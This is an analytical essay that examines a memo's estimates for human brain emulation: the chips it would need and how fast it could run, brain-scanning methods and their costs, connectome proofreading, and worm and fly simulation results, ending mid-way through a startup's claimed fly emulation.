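The memo rounds its three cases down to 40,000, 20,000 and 10,000 H100-equivalents. Even the pessimistic case stores the plasticity variables partly in 16 bits. If they need full precision, the total rises to about 4.5 petabytes, or some 55,000 chips, according to the appendix. All of these counts assume that every chip's memory is completely full, with no room for spikes in transit or the program itself.

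Sixteen bytes per synapse is enough for four 32-bit numbers, apparently the three variables of the Tsodyks-Markram model and the address of the receiving neuron. But a synapse also has a strength and a transmission delay. A program could make room by storing the total current that reaches each compartment, instead of a current for every synapse, but the fit would still be tight. The neurons themselves add little to the total. With five compartments per neuron and four variables per compartment, all 86 billion need about 7 terabytes.

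Nobody has shown that pruning is safe in a detailed brain model. The memo supposes that an emulation could lose 50% to 90% of its synapses, because a minority are much stronger than the rest. That might be acceptable for a generic brain, but it is riskier for a copy of a particular person, because many weak synapses may together hold a memory, and some of them would have grown stronger with further learning. Without pruning, a learning emulation needs roughly 40,000 to 55,000 H100s. The lower figures of 10,000 and 20,000 might be possible if pruning works.

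Holding an emulation in memory takes 3.6 times fewer of the newer 288-gigabyte chips than of H100s. The emulation doesn't run faster, because each chip has more neurons and synapses to update. Estimates of the world's stock of AI chips usually convert newer models into H100-equivalents by their speed at AI arithmetic, so they can misstate how many emulations the stock could hold.

An emulation may not need high-bandwidth memory for everything either. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) describe a brain simulator for LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. Each LineShine node has 64 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory and 512 gigabytes of slower, ordinary memory. The 18,432 nodes they used have about 10.6 petabytes of memory in total, enough for any case in the table. But running a learning emulation in real time would require each node to read and write about 0.6 terabytes per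 second at scattered addresses, a heavy load for ordinary memory.

### How fast it could run

Even an event-driven program needs to update the neurons every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time. The machine therefore has 100 microseconds to finish each step when running in real time, or 100/N microseconds at N times real time.

In the memo's calculation, each of 20,000 H100s holds 4.3 million neurons. Each neuron takes 345 operations per step, so a chip must do about 1.5 billion operations per step. This takes 11 microseconds at the chip's peak rate for 16-bit numbers, 1.3 × 10^14 operations per second. At five times real time, a step lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves nine for delivering spikes and updating synapses. At ten times real time, a step lasts 10 microseconds, which is too short even for the neuron calculations. At 100 times real time, a step lasts one microsecond, less than the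 1.07 microseconds a message takes to make a single hop on LineShine's network.

Adding chips would reduce the time spent on arithmetic. Running 100 times faster than real time would take about 230,000 H100s at peak speed, and the network would then become the main obstacle. It would limit speed less than the memo implies, because the memo's calculation assumes that every chip waits for all the others at every step. Spikes take time to travel along axons, so most needn't arrive by the next step. In the model that Feng and colleagues ran, the average delay was 76 steps, and their program uses this time to send spikes early and in batches. However, the shortest delay was one step, so neurons with very fast connections would have to share a chip.

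Five times real time is still optimistic, because the 11 microseconds assume that the chips run at peak speed and that data arrives instantly. Recent brain simulations have run far below peak, as the Blue Gene run of 2006 did. Feng and colleagues sustained 24.4 petaFLOPS on nodes with a combined peak of about 2,220 petaFLOPS, which is 1.1%. A detailed simulation of the mouse cortex on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer reached an estimated 7.3 petaFLOPS using most of the machine, whose full peak is 442 petaFLOPS. That is less than 2%. The memo's 20,000 chips would have to reach 11% of peak just to update the neurons in real time. Neuron equations suit graphics processors better than synapse calculations do, so 11% may be achievable, but no simulation near this scale has reached it.

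Moving the data takes longer than the arithmetic. The variables for 4.3 million five-compartment neurons fill about 170 megabytes even at 16 bits each, which is too much to keep on the processor. An H100 takes about 115 microseconds per step to read them from memory and write them back, so the emulation would run slower than real time. The remedy is to load a group of neurons, compute perhaps ten steps and then write them back, since the spikes due to arrive in the next millisecond have already been fired. This would cut the transfer time to about 12 microseconds per step, provided that few connections have delays shorter than a millisecond.

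Synaptic traffic also limits the emulation's speed. If each synapse receives one spike per second, a chip full of synapses must read and write its whole memory once per second of emulated brain activity. An H100 would have to move 160 gigabytes, which takes 0.05 seconds at full bandwidth. Scattered access typically achieves only 10 to 30% of full bandwidth, by the memo's estimate, so the transfer would take 0.18 to 0.53 seconds. The emulation could then run at about two to six times real time, or 0.6 to 1.9 times if neurons fire three times per second on average. Simpler neuron models would not raise this limit, and neither would the 288-gigabyte chip, which takes slightly longer than an H100 to read through its memory.

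On hardware of this kind, real time would be a good result and five times real time is close to the ceiling.

### The largest simulations so far

Researchers have simulated networks with as many neurons as a human brain. Lu, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, used 14,012 graphics processors (GPUs), and Feng and colleagues simulated a network with more synapses in 2026. Other groups have simulated smaller networks in more detail or with more careful accounting. Rin Kuriyama, Kaaya Akira and colleagues modelled the whole mouse cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer, in work that the University of Electro-Communications announced in November 2025. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, simulated parts of the macaque cortex and estimated how far their software could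 scale.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Machine | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-scale network, Lu and colleagues | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 119 times slower than real time |
| Human-scale network, Feng and colleagues | 86 billion | 100 trillion | LineShine, 18,432 nodes | 24.4 petaFLOPS sustained |
| Whole mouse cortex, Kuriyama and colleagues | 9 million | 26 billion | Fugaku, 145,728 nodes | 32 times slower than real time |
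| Macaque visual areas, Golosio and colleagues | 4.1 million | 24.2 billion | 32 GPUs | 15 times slower than real time |

Lu and colleagues used leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and one-millisecond steps, ten times longer than the memo assumes. One simulated second took 65 seconds to run when neurons fired about seven times per second and 119 seconds when they fired thirty times. The memo quotes only the slower figure. The simulation left out transmission delays, most types of receptor and ion channel, and all learning. It also gave each neuron at most 1,000 inputs on average, and only 100 in the cerebellum, which holds 69 billion of the neurons. These averages imply about 24 trillion connections, half the total the paper reports, perhaps because each connection acts through two types of receptor.

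The wiring came from MRI scans of Jianfeng Feng, the paper's corresponding author. Such scans show roughly how strongly one region connects to another but not individual connections, so the program drew those at random to fit the regional pattern. Lu and colleagues then adjusted the connection strengths until the model's simulated blood-oxygen signals matched Feng's brain scans, reaching a correlation of 0.93 at rest. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they had tuned the model to the same signals, and each point in the scan averages over about 3.6 million neurons. When they fed in activity from the visual cortex during a picture-rating task, the average correlation across the brain was 0.53. They also found that after tuning a network of 200 million neurons, they could get very similar signals from much larger ones. Since such different networks produce nearly the same signals,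 matching the scans can't show that the neurons are wired correctly.

Feng and colleagues doubled the number of synapses, but their method shows how far such records are from an emulation. They also started from MRI, and their program regenerates many of the synapses when it needs them instead of storing them all. It can do this because a computer's random numbers come from a fixed procedure, so the same starting value always produces the same connections. Lu's platform saves memory in a similar way. According to Golosio and colleagues, it stores no information about individual synapses, and its GPUs had only about five bytes of memory per synapse.

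An emulation can't use this trick because the wiring of a particular brain is data from a scan, which no short formula will reproduce. Any changes that learning makes to a synapse must be stored too. Both human-scale simulations therefore avoided the problem that determines the memo's chip count.

Network traffic was the other difficulty on LineShine. A typical process had to send spikes to about 19,000 others, in messages that averaged 357 bytes. Network links approach full speed only with packets of several thousand bytes, so sending the messages one at a time would use about 4% of a link's capacity. Feng and colleagues bundled messages heading the same way and relayed them in stages. The program kept 91% of its efficiency as they enlarged the model and the machine together, so size alone need not make spike traffic unmanageable.

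The mouse simulation is much smaller but far more detailed. Each neuron has hundreds of compartments, and Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute in Seattle told GeekWire that simulations this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time. But Neulite, the program that ran the model, accepts only the Allen Institute's "perisomatic" neurons, which have active ion channels near the cell body and passive dendrites. These dendrites can weaken and delay signals but can't fire local spikes, which are one of the main reasons for modelling so many compartments. According to the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*, the run represented a cortex at rest. Arkhipov said the model lacked plasticity, neuromodulators and detailed sensory input. He thinks a model of a whole macaque brain, with six billion neurons, could fit on Fugaku, but warned that building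 a model "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate".

Golosio and colleagues have the most ambitious plan among those that store every synapse. They estimate that their software could handle 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on JUPITER, a European supercomputer in Germany, but the largest network they ran had about 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses, on 1,024 GPUs. To test larger sizes, they had four processes build their shares of a network as if the rest existed. This shows whether the data would fit in memory but not how fast the network would run.

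Their macaque model is perhaps the best check on the memo's speed estimate. Each GPU held about 130,000 point neurons and 760 million synapses, and the model ran 15 times slower than real time. In the memo's estimate, each chip would handle 33 times as many neurons, with five compartments each, and run up to 75 times faster relative to real time. The macaque simulation used GPUs from 2017, and better software would help, but the gaps are large.

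### What a much faster emulation would need

Transistors respond in nanoseconds or less and neurons in milliseconds, but a single chip on the memo's machine loses nearly all of that advantage because it has to take turns calculating for 4.3 million neurons and billions of synapses. Many people have expected emulations to think far faster than humans, an intuition based on comparing one transistor with one neuron. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson supposed that a typical emulation would run about a thousand times faster than a person, and in *Superintelligence* (2014) Bostrom considered one that ran ten thousand times faster.

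At a thousand times real time, each step would last a tenth of a microsecond, in which light travels 30 metres, so neurons with fast connections would have to be physically close together. The neuron equations alone would need 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s, or 2.3 million H100s at peak speed. Reading and writing 3.5 petabytes of synapses a thousand times per second would take the full memory bandwidth of about as many chips again, and several times more if memory access were as inefficient as it is now.

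Hardware built for brain emulation would have to keep each synapse's state next to the circuit that updates it, so that very little data moves. Neuromorphic chips, whose layout imitates networks of neurons, partly do this. IBM's TrueNorth, from 2014, has a million neurons and 256 million synapses on each chip. Intel's Hala Point, installed at Sandia National Laboratories in 2024, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. About 75 Hala Points would match the human brain's neuron count, but matching its synapse count would take more than 1,300, because the machine has only about 110 synapses per neuron and the brain has 2,000. These figures are capacities, and nobody has loaded the machine with a model of a real brain of that size.

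Some analogue chips go further and give each simulated neuron its own physical circuit, whose voltage follows the neuron's equations directly. Heidelberg University's BrainScaleS chips run small networks about a thousand times faster than real time this way. The older expectations therefore don't conflict with any law of physics. But memory built into a processor takes up much more silicon per byte than high-bandwidth memory, and emulating a human brain needs petabytes of it. A circuit built for one neuron model is also hard to change after manufacture, whereas a program on a GPU can switch models in an afternoon. Most neuromorphic chips use simple point neurons, which suit event-driven hardware far better than Hodgkin-Huxley equations do. Until researchers know which neuron model is good enough, a company that builds a fast emulation machine risks building billions of circuits for the wrong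 one.

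## Scanning a brain: methods, time and cost

An emulation's wiring data has to come from a scan of one particular brain. Nobody has yet scanned a whole mouse brain finely enough to trace its connections. One of today's fastest electron microscopes, working alone, would need about 190,000 years to scan a human brain.

### Why the scan has to be so fine

The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres wide. To follow them and find the synapses, researchers usually want voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 10 to 20 nanometres on each side, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. With 10-nanometre voxels, a thin axon is five voxels across, enough to show the membrane between it and its neighbours, whereas with 50-nanometre voxels it is only one voxel across and blurs into the fibres packed around it. Even 10-nanometre voxels are too large to show gap junctions, the direct electrical connections between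 some neurons, which are about 2 nanometres wide.

Rare errors also add up along an axon. One millimetre of axon passes through 50,000 images if the images are 20 nanometres apart. Software that lost track of the axon once in every 10,000 images would lose it five times in that millimetre. Some human axons are far longer, running from the cortex to the lower spine.

Halving the width of a voxel multiplies the number of voxels by eight. If voxels are 10 nanometres wide, each cubic millimetre contains 10^15. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) puts the mouse brain at around 500 cubic millimetres and the human brain at around 1.2 million, which gives 5 × 10^17 voxels for the mouse and 1.2 × 10^21 for the human. Voxels 25 nanometres wide would cut both numbers nearly sixteenfold, but the thinnest axons would then be only two voxels wide.

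### Why a living brain won't do

Functional MRI can at best distinguish cubes about 100 micrometres on a side. In a human brain, an average cube of that size holds about 70 neurons and 140,000 synapses. Two-photon microscopes, which researchers use to watch neurons in living animals, resolve about a micrometre, but only in the outer millimetre or so of the brain, because tissue scatters light. Ordinary light microscopes can't separate points less than about 250 nanometres apart. Electron beams can resolve finer detail, but only in very thin slices, because they don't penetrate far into tissue. X-rays penetrate further, but a dose high enough to show synapses damages the tissue.

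Researchers therefore slice or swell dead tissue. Its great advantage is that chemicals can preserve it, so a laboratory can spend years imaging it, whereas a recording from a living brain must capture activity as it happens.

### Electron microscopy

Technicians first pump fixative through the animal's blood vessels as it dies. They then remove the brain and soak it in osmium or other heavy metals, which bind to cell membranes so that they stand out under an electron beam. The metal has to spread evenly through the tissue. According to *The Mind of a Mouse* (Abbott, Bock and colleagues, 2020), the hurdles to a mouse connectome include staining nearly a cubic centimetre of brain uniformly and cutting it up without losing any sections. A human brain is more than a thousand times that size, so technicians would have to divide it into slabs before staining.

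They then cut the tissue into sections, typically 30 to 100 nanometres thick, and image each one. Some microscopes send the beam through the section. Others scan the surface of a block and then shave off a layer with a diamond knife or an ion beam, which can remove as little as 5 nanometres at a time. The fastest machines split the beam into 91 smaller ones that scan side by side. They record up to 3.6 billion voxels per second in bursts, but average 100 to 200 million because of stoppages and sample changes.

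Software aligns the images into a single volume and marks which voxels belong to which cell. It makes two kinds of mistake, breaking one neuron into pieces or joining two neurons together. Misaligned or missing sections cause many of these mistakes. Human proofreaders look for them on screen and correct them.

The resulting scan records shape in detail, including membranes, synapses and even the small sacs of transmitter inside them, but very little chemistry. Different receptor proteins look alike under an electron microscope, and so do different ion channels. Researchers can tag particular proteins, but only one or two in any section. A modeller using the scan has to infer each synapse's strength from its size and appearance.

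### Expansion microscopy

Expansion microscopy, introduced in 2015, enlarges the tissue rather than improving the microscope's resolution. In one protocol that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, technicians fix the brain, cut it into sections 50 to 70 micrometres thick and soak them in chemicals that form a gel throughout the tissue. They loosen the connections between proteins and add water, which makes the gel swell and moves the proteins apart. They repeat this with further gels to enlarge the tissue again. Then they stain it with a dye that attaches to nearly all proteins, which shows the outlines of cells, and with antibodies that pick out particular proteins. The protocol takes four to five days and works with a standard confocal microscope.

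The best demonstration so far is LICONN, which a team led by Tavakoli published in 2025. They swelled pieces of mouse cortex about sixteenfold in each direction and reached an effective resolution of about 20 nanometres across and 50 in depth. Software written for electron microscopy could trace the neurons about as accurately as it does in electron images. The images also showed which synapses excite and which inhibit, and where gap junctions lie. Other groups have imaged more than twenty proteins in one specimen by washing out the antibodies and staining again.

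Scaling this up to a human brain would be awkward. Sixteenfold swelling in each direction multiplies volume by 4,096, so a 1.2-litre brain would become about 4,900 litres of gel. A slice across the whole brain would swell to more than two metres wide, and technicians would have to cut it into many pieces and later match up the edges. Gels can also swell unevenly and distort the tissue inside them.

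### From microscope speed to microscope-years

A 91-beam electron microscope that images 200 million voxels per second covers 6.3 cubic millimetres a year at 10-nanometre resolution. LICONN imaged 0.001 cubic millimetres in 6.5 hours, a rate of 1.35 cubic millimetres a year. The times in the table are each brain's volume divided by these rates, assuming the microscopes run day and night.

| Method | mm³ per year | Mouse, microscope-years | Human, microscope-years |
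|---|---|---|---|
| Electron, 200 million voxels per second | 6.3 | 79 | 190,000 |
| Electron, 100 million voxels per second | 3.2 | 160 | 380,000 |
| LICONN as demonstrated | 1.35 | 370 | 890,000 |
| LICONN tissue, faster microscope (hypothetical) | 75 | 7 | 16,000 |

The top row matches the calculation by Zanichelli and colleagues that twenty electron microscopes would take roughly four years to scan a mouse brain. No one has done this, although the 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition presents the figure as though someone had. The real projects are planned to go more slowly. One led by the Allen Institute aims to image 10 cubic millimetres in five years with two 91-beam microscopes, or one cubic millimetre per machine per year. Although much of that time will go into developing the method, at that pace scanning a whole mouse brain in five years would take 100 machines, rather than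 the 40 to 50 that Zanichelli and colleagues suggest.

If the sections for electron microscopy were 30 nanometres thick instead of 10, each voxel would be three times as deep, and scanning a human brain would take 63,000 microscope-years instead of 190,000.

The bottom row of the table is the memo's most hopeful case. It combines LICONN's tissue preparation with the speed of ExA-SPIM, a microscope that illuminates expanded tissue with a thin sheet of light and records 946 million voxels per second, 56 times LICONN's rate. ExA-SPIM has imaged whole mouse brains in a day, but its optics are too coarse to trace the thinnest axons. It resolves about 250 nanometres in tissue swollen fourfold, so in tissue swollen sixteenfold it would resolve a little over 60, which is wider than those axons. A new lens under development should reach 50 to 150 nanometres with somewhat less swelling. Reaching the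 memo's figure would require a microscope as fast as ExA-SPIM and about three times as sharp. It would also have to image dimmer tissue, because the swelling spreads the same fluorescent labels through a much larger volume. Nobody has demonstrated this combination, though it doesn't look impossible.

### The price of a human scan

The memo puts the cost of scanning a human brain by electron microscopy at around $100 billion. It uses prices from the 2025 report, where an advanced electron microscope costs $0.5 million to $10 million and maintenance costs about as much again over three to five years. If each microscope lasts five years, the scan would require 38,000 of them, at a total cost of $38 billion to $760 billion including maintenance.

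Other figures suggest that $100 billion is a low estimate. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated that imaging one mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million, as Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* reports. A human brain is 2,400 times larger, so imaging one at the same cost per cubic millimetre would cost $480 billion to $720 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues quote running costs of $1,000 to $5,000 per hour for each microscope, which would bring the total to at least $1.7 trillion. A project this size would presumably pay less for its microscopes than laboratories do today, but none of these figures includes the cost of tracing neurons.

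For the expansion method, the memo estimates a cost of $4 billion, based on 16,000 microscopes used for one year at $250,000 each, the top of the range for ExA-SPIM. A five-year scan would need a fifth as many microscopes. The estimate leaves out wages for the 1,000 to 2,000 people the memo says would probably be needed to prepare the tissue. It also leaves out further rounds of staining, and five rounds would mean imaging the entire brain five times. Since the microscope in the estimate doesn't exist, the $4 billion is better read as a target for engineers than as a budget for a funder.

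### Proofreading

Human proofreading has so far cost more than imaging in connectomics. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) reproduces Wellcome's cost breakdown for a mouse brain: $300 million for imaging, $800 million for alignment and automatic tracing, and $7 billion to $21 billion for human proofreading. Payne writes that proofreading accounts for more than 95% of the cost, but by these figures its share is between 86% and 95%. Wellcome estimates the labour at about 100,000 person-years.

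The time needed to correct a neuron varies widely. Spread over the mouse's 70 million neurons, 100,000 person-years comes to about three hours each. But an expert whom Zanichelli and colleagues consulted said that correcting just the local part of one pyramidal neuron's axon in the mouse cortex takes about 40 hours. In a 2024 reconstruction of a cubic millimetre of human cortex, reviewers spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron, and the first release contained 104 corrected cells out of about 16,000. At 3.5 hours per neuron, a whole human brain would take 300 billion hours, or a year's work for 150 million people.

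Software is quickly reducing the work of proofreading. In *Autoproof*, Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained a model on corrections people had already made to a connectome of the male fruit fly. They found it could deliver 90% of the value of one proofreading procedure for a fifth of the cost. It also attached 200,000 stray fragments to neurons without human help, a task that would have taken a proofreader four years, but this raised the completeness of the wiring by only 1.3 percentage points. PATHFINDER, a system from Google researchers and others, generates many ways of assembling fragments into a neuron and then identifies which assembly has a plausible shape. Its developers reported an 84-fold increase in proofreading speed on high-quality images.

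If that gain held across a whole mouse brain, proofreading would take about 1,200 person-years and cost $83 million to $250 million, less than the imaging. Proofreading a human brain would still take 1.8 million person-years. Mapping a human connectome therefore requires software that works with almost no human supervision.

Another approach is to label the neurons to make them easier for software to trace. E11 Bio, the non-profit that Payne works for, uses viruses to make each neuron produce its own combination of 18 proteins, which allows up to 262,144 different barcodes. If a section is missing, the software can match the barcodes on either side of the gap. In tests on mouse tissue, automatic tracing was eight times more accurate with barcodes than with a single colour. But neurons must be alive to make the proteins, so anyone who wanted a barcoded scan of their own brain would need gene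 therapy throughout it before they died. The best virus that Zanichelli and colleagues mention for delivery through the bloodstream reaches only 5% to 20% of the brain's cells.

### The falling cost per neuron

The cost of reconstructing a neuron, across all stages, has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the original worm connectome of 1986 to roughly $100 in recent projects on larval zebrafish, in 2025 dollars. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, projects a further fall towards $1 by 2030. That would be a 100-fold drop in about five years, whereas the earlier 165-fold drop took almost forty.

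At $100 per neuron, a mouse connectome would cost $7 billion and a human one $8.6 trillion. Meeting the summary's budget thresholds of $1 billion for a mouse and $100 billion for a human would require costs of about $14 and $1.20 per neuron, respectively.

Cost per neuron is also a poor guide to the cost of scanning larger brains, because mammalian neurons are bigger and more widely spread. A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fruit fly, but its brain is between 6,500 and 28,600 times larger, depending on which measurement of the fly brain one uses. The mouse brain therefore has 13 to 57 times as much tissue to image per neuron, and the human brain has about twice as much per neuron as the mouse brain. A method that costs $100 per neuron in a small fish could cost far more per neuron in a person.

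### No mouse connectome yet

Complete connectomes exist only for small animals, most recently the male fruit fly that Januszewski and Jain (2026) describe in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is the cubic millimetre of visual cortex that the MICrONS consortium published in April 2025. It contains about 120,000 neurons and, according to Princeton University (2025), more than half a billion connections. The researchers had also recorded activity in the same tissue while the mouse watched video clips. The sample is 0.2% of the brain, and proofreaders had corrected only about 1,700 of its axons by January 2025.

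Current projects aim for ten times that volume. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began a $150 million programme in 2023. Its eventual aim, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *From the BRAIN Director*, is a complete wiring diagram of the mouse brain and a coarser one of the human brain. A Harvard-led project in the programme is mapping 10 cubic millimetres in and around the hippocampus, under a grant due to run until August 2028. NIH's *BRAIN CONNECTS* abstract for the project notes that the whole mouse brain is 50 times larger. Changes in NIH priorities seem to have disrupted the project's funding in early 2025, though the technical work appears to have continued. The Allen Institute is mapping another 10 cubic millimetres.

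In December 2024 Payne predicted a complete mouse connectome within five years, with E11 Bio increasing the volume it images about tenfold each year. The pilot study in *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* (Payne, Sheridan and colleagues, October 2025) covered about 0.01 cubic millimetres and traced only some of the neurons in it. If the volume grew tenfold every year from there, it would reach a whole mouse brain in mid-2030, but few laboratory methods scale that steadily.

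Not everyone in the field is trying to map the mouse brain. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) reports that Davi Bock, whose laboratory took the 21 million images behind the 2024 connectome of the female fly brain, is now building a service for smaller, comparative projects instead of looking for another "Mount Everest" to map. Forrest Collman of the Allen Institute told The New York Times (2025) that mapping the human brain feels "outside the range of what is possible" for now.

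### What faster computers and better AI can speed up

Alignment, tracing and proofreading are all software tasks, and they make up most of the cost of a mouse connectome today. Cheaper chips reduce the cost of automatic tracing, which would be the largest item in Wellcome's budget if PATHFINDER's gain carried over to the whole brain. Payne expects more efficient programs to reduce the cost of tracing by another factor of ten to a hundred.

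Computing can also solve the storage problem. At two bytes per voxel, a mouse brain fills about one exabyte (a million terabytes), and Payne estimates that storing the raw images in the cloud would cost over $1 billion. A human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, more than a tenth of the world's estimated storage capacity in 2025. But a recent compression method shrinks electron microscope images up to 128-fold without harming the tracing. At that ratio, a human brain would take around 20 exabytes. The finished wiring diagram would take only a few petabytes.

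Fixatives, stains and gels have to diffuse through tissue, and faster processors don't speed that up. By the memo's estimate, the chemistry alone would take several weeks however much equipment was available. Cutting also takes time, as does imaging, because a microscope must collect enough electrons or light from each voxel to make membrane distinguishable from background. A laboratory can shorten the imaging only by adding machines. The hypothetical expansion scan would require 16,000 microscopes to finish in a year or about 190,000 to finish in a month, with staff, robots and floor space in proportion.

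AI can still reduce the laboratory work indirectly. The LICONN team trained a model to predict where certain synaptic proteins lie from the general protein stain alone, which could save whole rounds of staining and imaging. AI might also help design faster microscopes, though people or robots would still have to build and test them. With today's electron microscopes, a human scan would cost hundreds of billions of dollars even if proofreading were free and perfect.

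## From wiring diagram to working model: results in worms, flies and mice

A perfect scan would not be enough to run a brain. Biologists published a wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, but forty years later nobody has turned it into a program that does everything the worm does. The obstacle is that behaviour depends on many things a wiring diagram doesn't show. Computing power is sufficient, because an ordinary home computer can simulate the worm's 302 neurons.

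### What a connectome leaves out

To a modeller, a connectome is a large table of the number of synapses from each neuron to every other, sometimes with a sign showing whether those synapses excite or inhibit. The table lacks the exact strength of each synapse, the delay before its signal arrives, and the electrical properties of the neurons (Patrick Mineault, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, 2026). To simulate a brain from this table, modellers have to add data or make assumptions about the types of neurons and the signals they send (The Transmitter, *Connectomics 2.0*).

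Some signals don't pass through synapses. The worm's genome encodes more than 300 neuropeptides, small molecules that spread between cells and change how they respond for seconds to hours. Biologists have identified 461 peptide-receptor pairs, but according to Zanichelli and colleagues, no simulation of the worm included neuropeptides as of 2025.

Fitting the model to recordings of the brain's activity may not fill these gaps, because different settings can match the recordings equally well. Suppose neuron C receives input from neurons A and B, and its activity is c = pa + qb, where a and b are the activities of A and B, and p and q are unknown connection strengths. If A and B are always equally active, the recordings determine only the sum p + q. If that sum is 1, strengths of 1 and 0 fit perfectly, but so do 0 and 1, or 3 and −2. An experimenter can measure p directly by silencing B while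 A stays active.

Neuroscientists can genetically modify neurons so that light switches them on or off, a technique called optogenetics. Randi and colleagues used it to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time while a microscope recorded the others, and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often took different routes from those expected from the wiring, because neurons also influence each other through chemicals released outside synapses.

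Repeating this experiment on every pair of neurons in a fly would be infeasible, since 140,000 neurons form about 20 billion ordered pairs. Pospisil and colleagues propose testing only the roughly two million pairs (0.01%) that share a synapse. This shortcut assumes that unconnected neurons barely affect each other. Randi's results show that the assumption fails in worms, and nobody has checked it across a whole fly brain.

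### Forty years of worm models

The 1986 worm diagram took fifteen years to make and combined parts of five animals, including a larva and a male. Biologists have since mapped about ten individual worms and found that 40% to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. It is unclear how much these differences affect behaviour, so modellers don't know how closely they need to match any one diagram.

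OpenWorm, a volunteer project launched in 2011, set out to simulate the whole worm from its ion channels upwards. Researchers had recorded electrically from only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the project used values from related channels in other species. Its simulated neurons can make a simulated body crawl, but in the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, the body sends no signals back to the neurons. Unlike real worms, the model doesn't learn or steer by smell or temperature.

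BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, closes that loop. It models 136 neurons using 14 types of ion channel, divides each neuron into compartments less than two micrometres long, and connects the neurons to a body with 96 muscles. The simulated worm zigzags towards a chemical attractant much as a real one does.

The evidence that BAAIWorm works for the right reasons is weaker. Zhao and colleagues checked five neurons against electrical recordings and assigned values to the rest by grouping them with similar cells. They then adjusted the synapses until the correlations between neurons resembled those recorded in real worms, without requiring each synapse to have the effect its known transmitter should have. The remaining mean squared error was 0.076, or a typical error of about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. The simulated worm stopped moving forward properly when they deleted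 the synapses, which shows that the model needs its connections but not that their strengths are right. BAAIWorm also includes fewer than half of the worm's neurons and can't learn.

Better recordings would help, but neural activity is hard to record even in worms. One of the best datasets covers about 150 head neurons in some 60 freely moving worms, for 16 minutes each, with fewer than two measurements per second. No dataset yet covers 90% of the neurons in the worm's body.

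Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks to predict activity recorded from 284 worms, without using the wiring. The networks predicted reasonably well for 20 to 30 steps of about 0.7 seconds each. In the type of network that improved fastest with more data, each doubling of the data divided the error by about 1.57. At that rate, predicting 180 steps, or about two minutes, would take recordings from some 8,400 worms, and the network would still be a simulation rather than an emulation.

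### A fly brain with one adjustable number

The best evidence that wiring can predict behaviour comes from the fruit fly. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated 127,400 neurons from the female fly connectome as leaky integrate-and-fire units with identical properties. The model treated each neuron's synapses as excitatory or inhibitory based on the transmitter it releases, which software had predicted from the microscope images.

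They adjusted only one number, the effect of a single synapse on the receiving neuron's voltage. They chose 0.275 millivolts because that value made a known feeding circuit respond about as strongly as it should. Given the model's other constants, about 160 synapses must deliver a spike at the same moment to make a resting neuron fire.

When Shiu and colleagues activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube. This happened in every run with the real connection strengths, but in only one of 100 runs with shuffled ones. The result therefore depended on the fly's wiring rather than on a general property of large networks.

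The researchers then tested 106 types of neuron in living flies, using light to activate each type and watching whether the proboscis moved. The model had predicted that 11 types would move it, and 10 of them did. It had predicted that the other 95 would not, but four did.

The model also predicted that a little-studied class of taste neurons, called Ir94e, would suppress feeding except when the sugar signal was strong. Biologists had thought these neurons attracted flies to food, but experiments on flies confirmed both parts of the prediction. In a separate grooming circuit, the model correctly predicted that one group of touch-sensitive neurons would fail to activate a cell to which it connects directly through 78 synapses, a result that could not have been predicted by counting the synapses between them.

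Experiments agreed with 91% of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test. This figure makes the model look somewhat better than it is, because 106 of the predictions were about whether a neuron type affects the proboscis, and most types don't. The model was right about 101 of these (95%), but predicting "no effect" every time would have been right about 92 (87%). On the remaining tests, the model was right 84% of the time.

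Two of the model's failures suggest what it is missing. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so inhibiting a neuron that would normally be active has no effect. This may be why the model wrongly predicted that an inhibitory cell type called Phantom plays no part in extending the proboscis. The model also missed the role of another cell type, Usnea. When the researchers disrupted a gene in Usnea cells that flies need to process neuropeptides, the flies' feeding response weakened, just as it did when they silenced the cells. Usnea therefore probably works through neuropeptide signals, which a connectome omits.

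Lappalainen and colleagues instead filled the gaps by training their model on a task. They gave it the wiring of 64 cell types in the fly's visual system and trained it to detect motion in film clips, which set the unknown connection strengths and time constants for each type. The trained model reproduced the known responses of the fly's motion-detecting cells, but did much worse without the correct wiring. However, the method works only if the modeller knows what the circuit is for, and emulation was meant to make that knowledge unnecessary.

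### Eon Systems' virtual fly

In March 2026 a startup announced that it had connected a complete fruit fly brain emulation to a virtual body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The startup's chief executive posted, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". In the accompanying video, a fly walks towards slices of banana, stops to clean dust from its antennae and then eats.

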